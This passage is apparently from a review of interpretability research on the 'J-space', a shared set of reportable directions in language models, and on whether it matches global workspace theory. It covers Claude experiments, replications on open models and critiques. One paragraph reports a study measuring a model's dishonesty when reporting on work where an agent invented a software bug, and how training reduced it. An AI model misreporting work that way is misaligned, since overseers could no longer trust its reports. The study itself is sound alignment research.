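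They then tried 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The intended answer ranked first in 76 of 192 swaps, or 101 when they doubled the edit's strength. At normal strength, swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries but none of 48 with numbers. Swaps worked best for concepts that were already strongly present in the J-space. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its representation of a number may not match the J-lens vector for the number's token.

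The country results pass the test of wide reach in a way most ablations can't, because when the shared content changed, several different computations responded correctly to the new content. The number results limit how far this conclusion extends.

The MLPs in the network's middle layers also amplify J-space directions more than random ones. The researchers fed each direction into the next layer's MLP and compared the size of the output with that for random directions. For J-lens vectors, the relative gain was close to 1 in the early layers, rose to about 10 in the middle and fell again near the top. For the output directions of single neurons, it stayed near 1 throughout.

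They also sorted autoencoder features into six equal groups by how closely each aligned with the J-space, then found which feature best matched each neuron's input weights. In some early workspace layers, the best match came from the most aligned group for up to 42% of neurons and from the least aligned group for 6%. Chance would give 17% for each group.

High gain is partly a consequence of the method. The J-lens selects directions with consistent effects on the final vector, and a direction that the next MLP amplifies is more likely to have such effects. A stricter comparison would use directions that affect the final vector just as strongly but don't correspond to words.

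Attention carries J-space contents to later positions. For each head, the researchers measured how strongly its value and output matrices amplify J-lens vectors, and whether the vectors stay recognisable. They called the top 1% of heads in the workspace layers "broadcast heads". When they ablated these heads, 67% of the original top-25 tokens remained at the most affected layers, compared with 86% when they ablated random heads from the same layers. The most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

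Removing the broadcast heads hardly affected most ordinary predictions, but it reduced the rate at which the model named an injected concept from 0.54 to 0.09. Removing random heads did not reduce this rate. The task requires moving information between positions, because the researchers insert the concept in the user's message and the model names it later.

A training experiment suggests that J-space contents also affect behaviour when nobody asks about them. The researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect on what it was doing, and trained it only on reflections that drew on ethical principles. They then tested it without such questions, on a task where it had to report on work in which an agent had invented a software bug. After the training, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became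 more common in its J-space. Ablating 176 related J-lens directions raised the score back to 0.22 but did not change the original model's score. On a second benchmark, similar ablation reversed only part of the improvement, so the training had probably changed more than these directions.

### An abrupt choice between two countries

To test for an all-or-none outcome, Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and completed them with a mixture of two country names. If e_A and e_B are the embeddings of the two names, the mixed embedding is

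(1 − α)e_B + αe_A

They increased α from 0 to 1 for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. At each layer, they measured how far the activation had moved along the line from the pure-B activation (0) to the pure-A activation (1).

In early layers, the activation moved roughly in proportion to α. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one end as α changed, then switched sharply to the other. This switching begins at the depth where several statistics based on the J-lens suggest that the lens's readings become meaningful. The mixed-name measurement doesn't use the lens, so it provides separate evidence that the model's processing changes there.

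The researchers also examined the mixture that was most ambiguous on average for each pair. In early layers, most trials were near 0.5. About halfway up, the J-space component formed two clusters near 0 and 1, while many trials were still in between for the remainder. By the middle of the workspace layers, both had split into clusters, though the J-space component was still more sharply divided.

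This is clearer evidence of an all-or-none outcome than the circuit studies provided, and it agrees with the stable regions that Janiak and colleagues found in other models. It still differs from ignition in the brain. A person can respond differently to the same stimulus on different trials, whereas a model's activations are normally the same every time for a fixed sentence and mixture, so the two clusters reflect differences between prompts. Activation outside the J-space also eventually makes the sharp switch.

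A mixed embedding is also unlike any token the model normally reads, so the layers may only be assigning it to the nearest familiar word. Like the blending experiment by Janiak and colleagues, this experiment removes one content as it adds the other, so it can't test rivalry between them. Dehaene and Naccache suggest varying the strength of a single stimulus, such as an image's contrast, which would test whether a weak signal stays out of the J-space altogether. Gurnee and colleagues say it is unclear whether competition for the J-space resembles ignition in the brain.

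### What the J-lens may miss

The J-lens has one vector per vocabulary token, so it has no single vector for a concept that takes several tokens. "Photosynthesis" appears at best as the fragment "phot". The researchers built a substitute lens covering about 12,700 common words by averaging activations from passages that stopped just before each word. Replacing its "Tchaikovsky" vector with its "Beethoven" vector changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from "Russian" to "German". But like the tuned lens, this method sometimes skipped intermediate steps and showed the answer.

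In the early workspace layers, the autoencoder features most aligned with the J-space had even higher MLP gain than the J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the lens only approximates the model's actual workspace directions. The figures of 25 directions and 10% of variance therefore describe what the lens can find, and the full workspace could be larger. Some readings also make no sense to people, and a list such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates the concepts.

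The lack of readable content in the first third of the network is also ambiguous. Those layers may not have formed any concepts that the model could report, or they may represent such concepts in a way that the lens misreads, because an average Jacobian is a poor guide to layers so far from the output. The experiment with mixed country names supports a real change around layer 38, but it can't rule out reportable content in earlier layers.

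The researchers also did not show that processing outside the J-space is divided into the separate modules that global workspace theory describes. The broadcast they found lacks the feedback loops that sustain the brain's workspace.

It is also unknown what determines whether a concept enters the J-space, although the task clearly has an influence. When the researchers asked the model what part of speech would come next in a passage, words for "adjective" appeared in the readings at three positions. When they asked for the next word instead, those words never appeared, even though the model correctly chose an adjective.

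Instructions can also put a concept into the J-space without changing how the model represents the text. When the model was told to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" became much stronger in its J-space, but the output of a probe for real Python code, with the probe's J-space component removed, hardly changed. Instructions don't fully control the J-space, since telling the model not to think about something left the concept there about as often as merely mentioning it did.

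These results resemble the state-dependent selection that workspace theory requires, but they don't identify the heads or neurons that do the selecting. Without knowing the mechanism, it is hard to tell whether a missing concept lost its place to another or no component wrote it into the J-space.

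## Replications, and the dispute over what was found

Only Anthropic can inspect the weights of the Claude models in the workspace experiments, but the Jacobian lens works on any language model with public weights. Other researchers have since applied it to about a dozen such models. They have reproduced some of the results but disagree about what the results mean.

### Tests on other transformers

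Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, repeated several of the experiments on Qwen3.6-27B for a commentary Anthropic invited him to write. He and two researchers he supervises, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, fitted their lens to 25 texts instead of 1,000. This probably didn't weaken their results much, since Gurnee and colleagues had found that ten texts work almost as well.

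Swapping concepts had a weak but positive effect on what Qwen reported. The lens also worked on multilingual prompts and misspelt words. Tests with poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of experimental error or because Qwen is a weaker model than Claude.

On two-step questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the hidden step. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of the country that makes champagne. If the direction for "Paris" is roughly the direction for "France" plus one for "capital city", the model could combine the two in parallel without first working out the country. Swapping "France" would then change the answer only because it changes part of "Paris". In Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the hidden step took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answer, which counts against this explanation. The explanation remains plausible for Qwen, and Nanda suspects that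 the two-step questions Qwen could answer were too easy to need a separate step.

The layers of Qwen also divided less clearly into blocks. Gurnee and colleagues had compared the geometry of the J-lens vectors at every pair of layers, and in Sonnet 4.5 they found an early block, a middle block that they identify with the workspace, and a final block related to imminent output. Qwen had two or three overlapping bands in place of the single middle block.

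Nanda's group also reported a new finding in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases. Several tokens that mean roughly "what does this mean?" appeared in the J-lens readings of ambiguous sentences. Steering against these directions made the model worse at recognising puns. In one example, it responded to "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" with nutritional advice. The finding is preliminary, since ablating the same directions had little effect. If it holds up, the J-space contains information about the model's current task as well as the topic of the text.

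Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, got stronger results from the same Qwen model, with a lens fitted to 1,000 texts. They also tested two smaller models, Ouro and Huginn, which run some or all of their layers repeatedly:

| Test | Claude | Qwen3.6-27B | Ouro | Huginn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reports the swapped concept | 59–88% | 69% | 80% | 98% |
| Swapping a hidden step gives the matching answer | 54–70% | 52% | 29% | 6% |
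| The same kind of swap works across many questions | 40% | 42% | 38% | 13% |
| Model names an injected concept | Most concepts | 0% | 31% | 0% |

Qwen comes close to Claude on the first three tests. A "France" direction that contained part of "Paris" would also produce successful swaps, so the 52% doesn't rule out that explanation. Huginn's low scores are partly due to limited ability, since it answered only 28% of the two-step questions correctly without any intervention.

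The last row shows a clear failure to replicate. Claude could often name a concept that researchers had planted in its activations, but Qwen never did in 101 attempts. Ouro succeeded, and Wang and Reid suspect this is because its developers trained it to predict the next token at the end of every loop. But the models differ in many other ways, and Claude also succeeded.

### What recurrence changes

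Ordinary transformers lack the recurrent loops that sustain the brain's workspace, so models that repeat their layers can be used to test whether loops matter. Ouro runs its whole stack of 48 layers four times. In Wang and Reid's experiment, Huginn runs a core of four layers 16 times, adding the encoded input again each time. Wang and Reid treated each run of a layer as a separate layer and fitted lenses to the end of each loop as well as to the final output.

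Ouro rebuilds its J-space contents in each loop. In a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the J-space in the first loop contained only words such as "boots" and "footwear". "Italy" appeared in the second loop and was readable in the later ones. But when the researchers mapped the second loop's activations onto the third loop with an average Jacobian, "Italy" was no longer readable. They infer that each loop converts its results into a form close to output tokens, from which the next loop derives the concept again.

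This makes Ouro resistant to edits. Swapping a concept in all of loops 2 to 4 changed the answer to match in 38% of trials, compared with 21% for swapping it in loop 2 alone. When the edit to loop 2 alone failed, the new answer typically reached rank 7 by the end of that loop, then fell to rank 44 as the original answer returned to first place.

In Huginn, a hidden answer can stay readable from the second or third repetition to the sixteenth because the model keeps recomputing it from the input rather than holding it in memory. When Wang and Reid stopped adding the encoded input from the eighth repetition onwards, the median rank of the hidden answers fell from 11 to 2,749 within one repetition and soon reached chance level.

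So both models have reportable contents that influence their answers, but neither sustains a finished content as recurrent loops in the brain are supposed to. Recurrence also doesn't seem necessary for the effects in the table, since Qwen has none and did best of the open models on two of the four tests.

Mamba models, a type of state-space model, are recurrent in a different way because they keep a running state from token to token. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), Wang and Reid fitted one lens to the residual stream and another to the running state, then checked whether each could recover known hidden steps on six kinds of task. In the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, the state lens did better on all six, and combining the two lenses was better still on five.

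One prompt was a question about what lies across the northern border of the US state where the Space Needle stands. "Seattle", which the prompt never mentions, was the top reading in one layer's running state from the word "Needle" to the end. In the residual stream, it dropped out of the top 100 at every layer during the words "its northern border" and returned at the last position. A concept missing from the residual stream can therefore still be available elsewhere. In a transformer, the key-value cache might serve the same purpose, since later positions can retrieve information computed at earlier ones.

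Wang and Reid also found that a model able to report a concept could not always reason with it. Exchanging two concepts' coordinates can push the activation the wrong way if the old concept is the weaker one, so they tried an edit that always pushes towards the new concept. In Mamba-2, this put the new concept among the five most likely next tokens in 99% of trials, up from 34%. On two-step questions, though, models often just named the new concept. For instance, when the edit replaced Einstein with Newton in a question about a first name, the right answer was "Isaac", and "Newton" did not count. These models are small and often fail such questions without any edit, so larger ones might do better.

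### Concepts without roles

In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the J-space contains some record of who does what to whom in Qwen3.6-27B and Google's Gemma 3 12B and 27B. It should if many processes rely on it for reasoning, because a model's plan to deceive its user and a user's plan to deceive the model involve the same concepts and differ only in the roles.

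The test sentences described, for example, a doctor treating someone or someone treating the doctor, and their word order and grammar varied so that position alone did not reveal the doctor's role. A linear probe on the full residual stream distinguished the roles almost perfectly. A probe on the J-space component did worse than one on the same number of random directions.

The researchers then pushed activations along a direction that separates the two roles, which changed the models' answers about who did the treating. But an edit that reassigned the roles should have had opposite effects on sentences where the doctor treats someone and sentences where the doctor is treated. These edits showed no more of that pattern than control edits of the same strength. Ablating the ten most active J-lens directions specifically impaired the ability to track roles in only one of the three models, the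 larger Gemma.

A model that answers questions about roles correctly must represent those roles somewhere, and at least two of these models seem to do so mostly outside the J-space. This is further evidence that the J-space isn't a single route, and it makes the J-space look more like a list of topics than a store of complete thoughts. However, the lens has only one direction per token, so a richer workspace could contain roles that the lens can't express.

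### A set, a stream or a workspace

Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long anticipated this possibility in their commentary. They distinguish the J-space from a hypothetical "W-space", the model's actual workspace. The W-space might include separate representations for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on. The J-space would then only approximate the W-space, and measurements of its capacity could be too low.

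They also separate three claims that the word "workspace" tends to run together:

- Privileged set: some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning, while most are not.
- Privileged stream: these representations also form a unit, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what effects the contents have.
- Global workspace: the stream also connects specialised modules and broadcasts the same information to all of them.

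Butlin and his co-authors consider the privileged set well supported, and they see signs of a stream but are not convinced there is one. A model could have one mechanism that makes some representations available for arithmetic and another that makes others available for creative writing, with little interaction between them. The J-lens would find both kinds of representation, because both make certain words more likely. The strongest evidence for a shared mechanism is that some attention heads preferentially copy J-space contents to later positions. But the published scores are averages, so each head might copy only some of the contents. A full workspace would also require the rest of the model to consist of modules, which nobody has shown.

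The later studies make a unified stream look less likely, at least in the smaller models. If one mechanism governed all the effects of J-space contents, an edit that makes a concept reportable should usually make it available for reasoning too, but in the Mamba models it often didn't. The results in Claude were also uneven, since swaps across different kinds of question worked for countries but not for numbers.

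Nanda defends a claim close to that of a privileged set, which he calls a working memory, but takes no position on the comparison with a global workspace. He had expected to find something like it because it would be efficient. A calculation such as (3 + 4) × 2 has an intermediate result, 7, which appears in neither the question nor the answer, so one layer has to pass it to another through the residual stream. When many circuits produce a concept and many others use it, a shared direction means that each pair of circuits doesn't need its own code. This advantage disappears if only one circuit reads what another writes.

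This argument explains wide reach without competition. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves basketball, Chicago and many other associated facts before the rest of the sentence shows which one is relevant. The residual stream can hold all of these together, and later components use the relevant ones. An efficient working memory in Nanda's sense therefore requires common formats, but it doesn't have to exclude any information.

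### Does the lens find influence because it looks for it?

The J-lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output. Butlin and his co-authors point out that such directions could be expected to have large internal effects, whether or not they belong to a workspace. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out what the method favours. If v is a direction of length one and J is the average Jacobian, then

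‖Jv‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The first factor, a(v), is the average size of the change that a small push along v causes in the final vectors. The other two are scores between 0 and 1 for how consistent that change is, one across later positions and the other across texts.

Suppose one direction has an average effect of 4, with a consistency of 0.5 across positions and 0.25 across texts. Its score is 4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5. A direction with an effect of 1 but perfect consistency scores 1, so the lens picks it out more strongly. In small transformers trained on artificial sequences, this theory predicted fairly well which hidden variables the lens would pick out most strongly.

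Some of the evidence for broadcast therefore follows from the method. The high MLP gain does, and so do the broadcast heads, since directions with consistent effects at later positions are likely to be ones that attention heads copy. The J-space's small share of the variance does not follow from the method, but it is not evidence for a workspace either, because Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the lens selects can account for any share.

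Other results are harder to explain this way. A large average effect on the word "China" doesn't imply that swapping "France" for "China" will produce the right capital, language and continent. The effects were also selective, since swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed Claude's answers about a text but not the language in which it continued the text. Most importantly, the same method gives different results in different models. In Nemotron, NVIDIA's hybrid of Mamba and attention layers, the edit that always pushes towards the new concept made that concept reportable in all 621 trials. Yet exchanging concepts redirected only 15 of 90 two-step answers, although the unedited model got 49 of those questions right. Directions chosen for their effect on output can therefore fail to redirect reasoning, so their success in Claude is evidence about Claude and not just a result of how the directions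 were chosen.

The quality of the controls varies. In the looped-transformer study, removing the direction for the concept a question was about preserved only 61% to 72% of correct answers, while removing the direction for an unrelated word preserved all of them. But an unrelated word is barely present in the activation, so removing its direction changes little. Gurnee and colleagues used a stricter control, scaling the J-space part of a concept and the remainder to the same size before swapping them.

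Ostrow and colleagues describe variants of the lens that could provide an even better comparison, because they favour effects that change from token to token. If directions from these variants had equally wide reach inside the model, the J-space would not be special in that respect.

### Is the J-space only a measure of reportability?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a more radical objection in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. He argues that Gurnee and colleagues reduced global workspace theory to reportability and then measured reportability. If a theory equates conscious contents with reportable ones, and researchers also use reports to decide what is conscious, the theory's predictions will always match the evidence, which makes it unfalsifiable. He also notes that the simpler logit lens finds much of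 the same structure.

This is a serious criticism of claims about consciousness, but the bottleneck question depends on a narrower claim, that the contents a model can report are also the ones it uses to reason. That claim can be tested, and in some cases it proved false. The edits by Dawlah and colleagues changed what models said about roles without changing how they assigned them, and the Mamba edits often made a concept reportable without making it usable. On these tasks, the J-space behaves much as Hoel would expect. On the two-step questions given to Claude, however, the model's reports and reasoning do draw on the same contents.

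Hoel also offers a simpler description, in which the J-space is just internal processing gradually turning into output. Some contents don't fit this, because they appear in the J-space and then leave it without being output. In the looped-transformer study, words for unmentioned sports filled many places in Qwen's middle layers but none in its last eight, where the words it went on to say remained.

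Hoel's criticism of the layer blocks is stronger. He cites another researcher's analysis of several open models, in which Sonnet's three clear blocks do not appear, though he doesn't want to rely on it heavily. He also notes that Gurnee and colleagues called the boundary between the workspace and the final layers "somewhat post-hoc". Nanda's results for Qwen also support this criticism. But clear blocks don't seem necessary for the other effects. Huginn has no fixed middle band, yet it reported swapped concepts more reliably than any other model in the table. The evidence for a common format is therefore better than the evidence for a distinct set of workspace layers.

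### Ignition and capacity

Dehaene and Naccache call the result a landmark in consciousness research. They are impressed that nobody designed the J-space. Earlier attempts to build a workspace into a network started from the theory, whereas Claude seems to have developed one in training because it was useful. But they say ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated", and they want evidence that two contents interfere with each other.

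Gurnee and colleagues added experiments in response, including the one with mixed country names and the one that combined a calculation with another thought. Dehaene and Naccache accept that these experiments point to a system with limited capacity, but doubt that its limits resemble those of human working memory, which can hold three or four items. They suggest that the roughly 25 active directions may be facets of one state of mind, because many of the words are related.

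The experiment with mixed names has since given very different results in other models. Wang and Reid measured the width of the switch, which is the fraction of the mixing range over which the representation moves from 10% to 90% of the way from one country to the other. A smaller width means a more abrupt switch. The width was 0.10 in Qwen, 0.41 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.55 in Ouro. In Mamba-2 it was 0.23 in the residual stream but 0.92 in the running state, which is almost a steady change. Further training on reasoning reduced Ouro's width to 0.20. Not every model with reportable contents therefore switches abruptly, and whether one does may depend on training.

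The capacity measurements disagree even more. By one count, Qwen's J-space contained an average of 0.7 words from a long list it had read. A second way of reading the same activations gave 2.0. Wang and Reid contrast these numbers with Claude's 25, but that figure counts active directions rather than words. A closer comparison is the roughly six unrelated words that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude at a time. Ouro, with a tenth of Qwen's parameters, scored higher than Qwen by both methods. The smaller model is unlikely to hold more, so Wang and Reid conclude that the numbers reflect how much the lens can read rather than how much the models can store.

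Dehaene and Naccache also proposed a test based on conditioning research, in which people need awareness to link two stimuli separated by a gap but not two that overlap. In the version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last, and the number of words between them varies. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space impaired the model's predictions when the gap was long but not when the two words were adjacent. This suggests that the J-space helps carry information across long gaps, even though attention could retrieve the first word directly from the cache.

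### Two checklists from 2026

The experiments also changed how researchers assess transformers against workspace theory. In 2023, Butlin and colleagues had found only a weak case that language models have a workspace. In January 2026, before the J-space results, *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* (2026) rated GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models on six markers. It relied on what was publicly known about their architecture, and found at most partial evidence for any marker in the models themselves. Ratings for some markers improved when the assessment included the tools and memory features of deployed products. The table sets the ratings beside the evidence that has appeared since:

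| Marker | Rating in January 2026 | Later evidence from the J-space |
|---|---|---|
| Many processes write to and read from a shared state | Partial | One swap correctly changes several kinds of answer |
| Separate processes work independently | Partial | No evidence of distinct modules |
| A mechanism selects contents and suppresses the rest | Partial | Abrupt choice between two countries, mechanism unknown |
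| The shared state holds a limited number of items | Weak | Few contents at a time, displacement not established |
| Contents persist and the system updates them | Absent | Intermediate results follow one another within a pass |
| Goals affect which contents enter | Absent | Instructions change what appears |

The new evidence would justify a higher rating for the shared state, since the paper's criterion is that interventions affect more than one function. It also strengthens the case that goals matter. The rating for limited capacity should change less, because under this marker admitting one item must prevent others from having comparable influence. Under the paper's criteria, a genuine workspace must also be a necessary bottleneck for the tasks that depend on it. The J-space comes closest to meeting this requirement in two-step reasoning, but does not meet it for tasks such as continuing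 a text in Spanish.

Judging by architecture alone, the September framework paper *From cacophony to hierarchy* finds no real competition in a transformer, because attention weighs all tokens in parallel and nothing forces contents through a store of limited size. It then qualifies this in light of the J-space, concluding that a network without recurrence can still have broadcast and competition for limited capacity. Like Butlin and his co-authors, it regards the privileged set as well supported and the stream and full workspace as much less so. Because it draws on the same experiments and commentaries, its revised assessment is not independent confirmation.

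### Influence without a central place

Dennett's account of competition for influence fits many of the findings as well as workspace theory does. Both predict that a few contents will affect many later computations, so evidence that they do can't decide between the theories. The evidence about location favors Dennett's view. The J-space has no neurons or layers of its own, Ouro rebuilds its contents in every loop, and Mamba models keep reportable concepts in two places. But workspace theorists can accept this. Dehaene and Naccache expect the brain to have dedicated workspace neurons, though they regard this as an implementation detail that a machine need not share.

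The two accounts disagree more clearly about format. Dennett holds that contents can become influential without changing into a special format. In Sonnet 4.5, a common format seems to matter, which favours a workspace. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the part of a concept outside the J-space while holding its J-space coordinates fixed, the swap no longer affected what the model reported and rarely affected its two-step reasoning. Information about roles and the language of a text can act from outside the J-space, but it isn't known how many kinds of computation it can affect from there.

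Roles would therefore make a good test. Researchers could edit the residual stream to reverse who deceives whom while holding the J-space coordinates fixed, then ask the model who is lying, who should apologise and whom to warn. If all the answers changed, information about roles would be reaching many processes without using the common format, as Dennett's account allows. If only one answer changed, or none did, that would support the idea that contents need the format to reach many processes. Researchers would also need to look for a shared code for roles across tasks, to check that the lens isn't missing a part of the workspace that represents roles.

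Researchers could also separate the accounts by testing whether contents compete for room. They could take a prompt in which "France" influences several answers, add more and more unrelated concepts to the J-space, and measure whether swapping "France" for "China" still changes those answers. They would need to compare this with adding random vectors of the same length, because normalisation shrinks every content when the residual stream vector grows. If the store is limited, "France" should lose influence whatever the added concepts are about. If it loses influence only to concepts that favour a different answer to the same question, contents compete over particular outcomes, as in Dennett's comparison with political coalitions, rather than for places in a shared store.
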